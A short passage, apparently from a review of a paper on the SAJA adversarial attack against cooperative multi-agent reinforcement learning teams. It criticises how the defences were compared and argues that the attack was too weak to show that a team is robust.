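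None of the three defences trained teams against perturbed observations and perturbed commands together, although SAJA uses both. The comparison includes no defended version of FACMAC with three predators, the undefended team that SAJA hurt most. The earlier comparison with random noise also showed that the attack was fairly weak. Oikarinen and colleagues note that stronger attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers, so a small loss under SAJA would not show that a team is robust.
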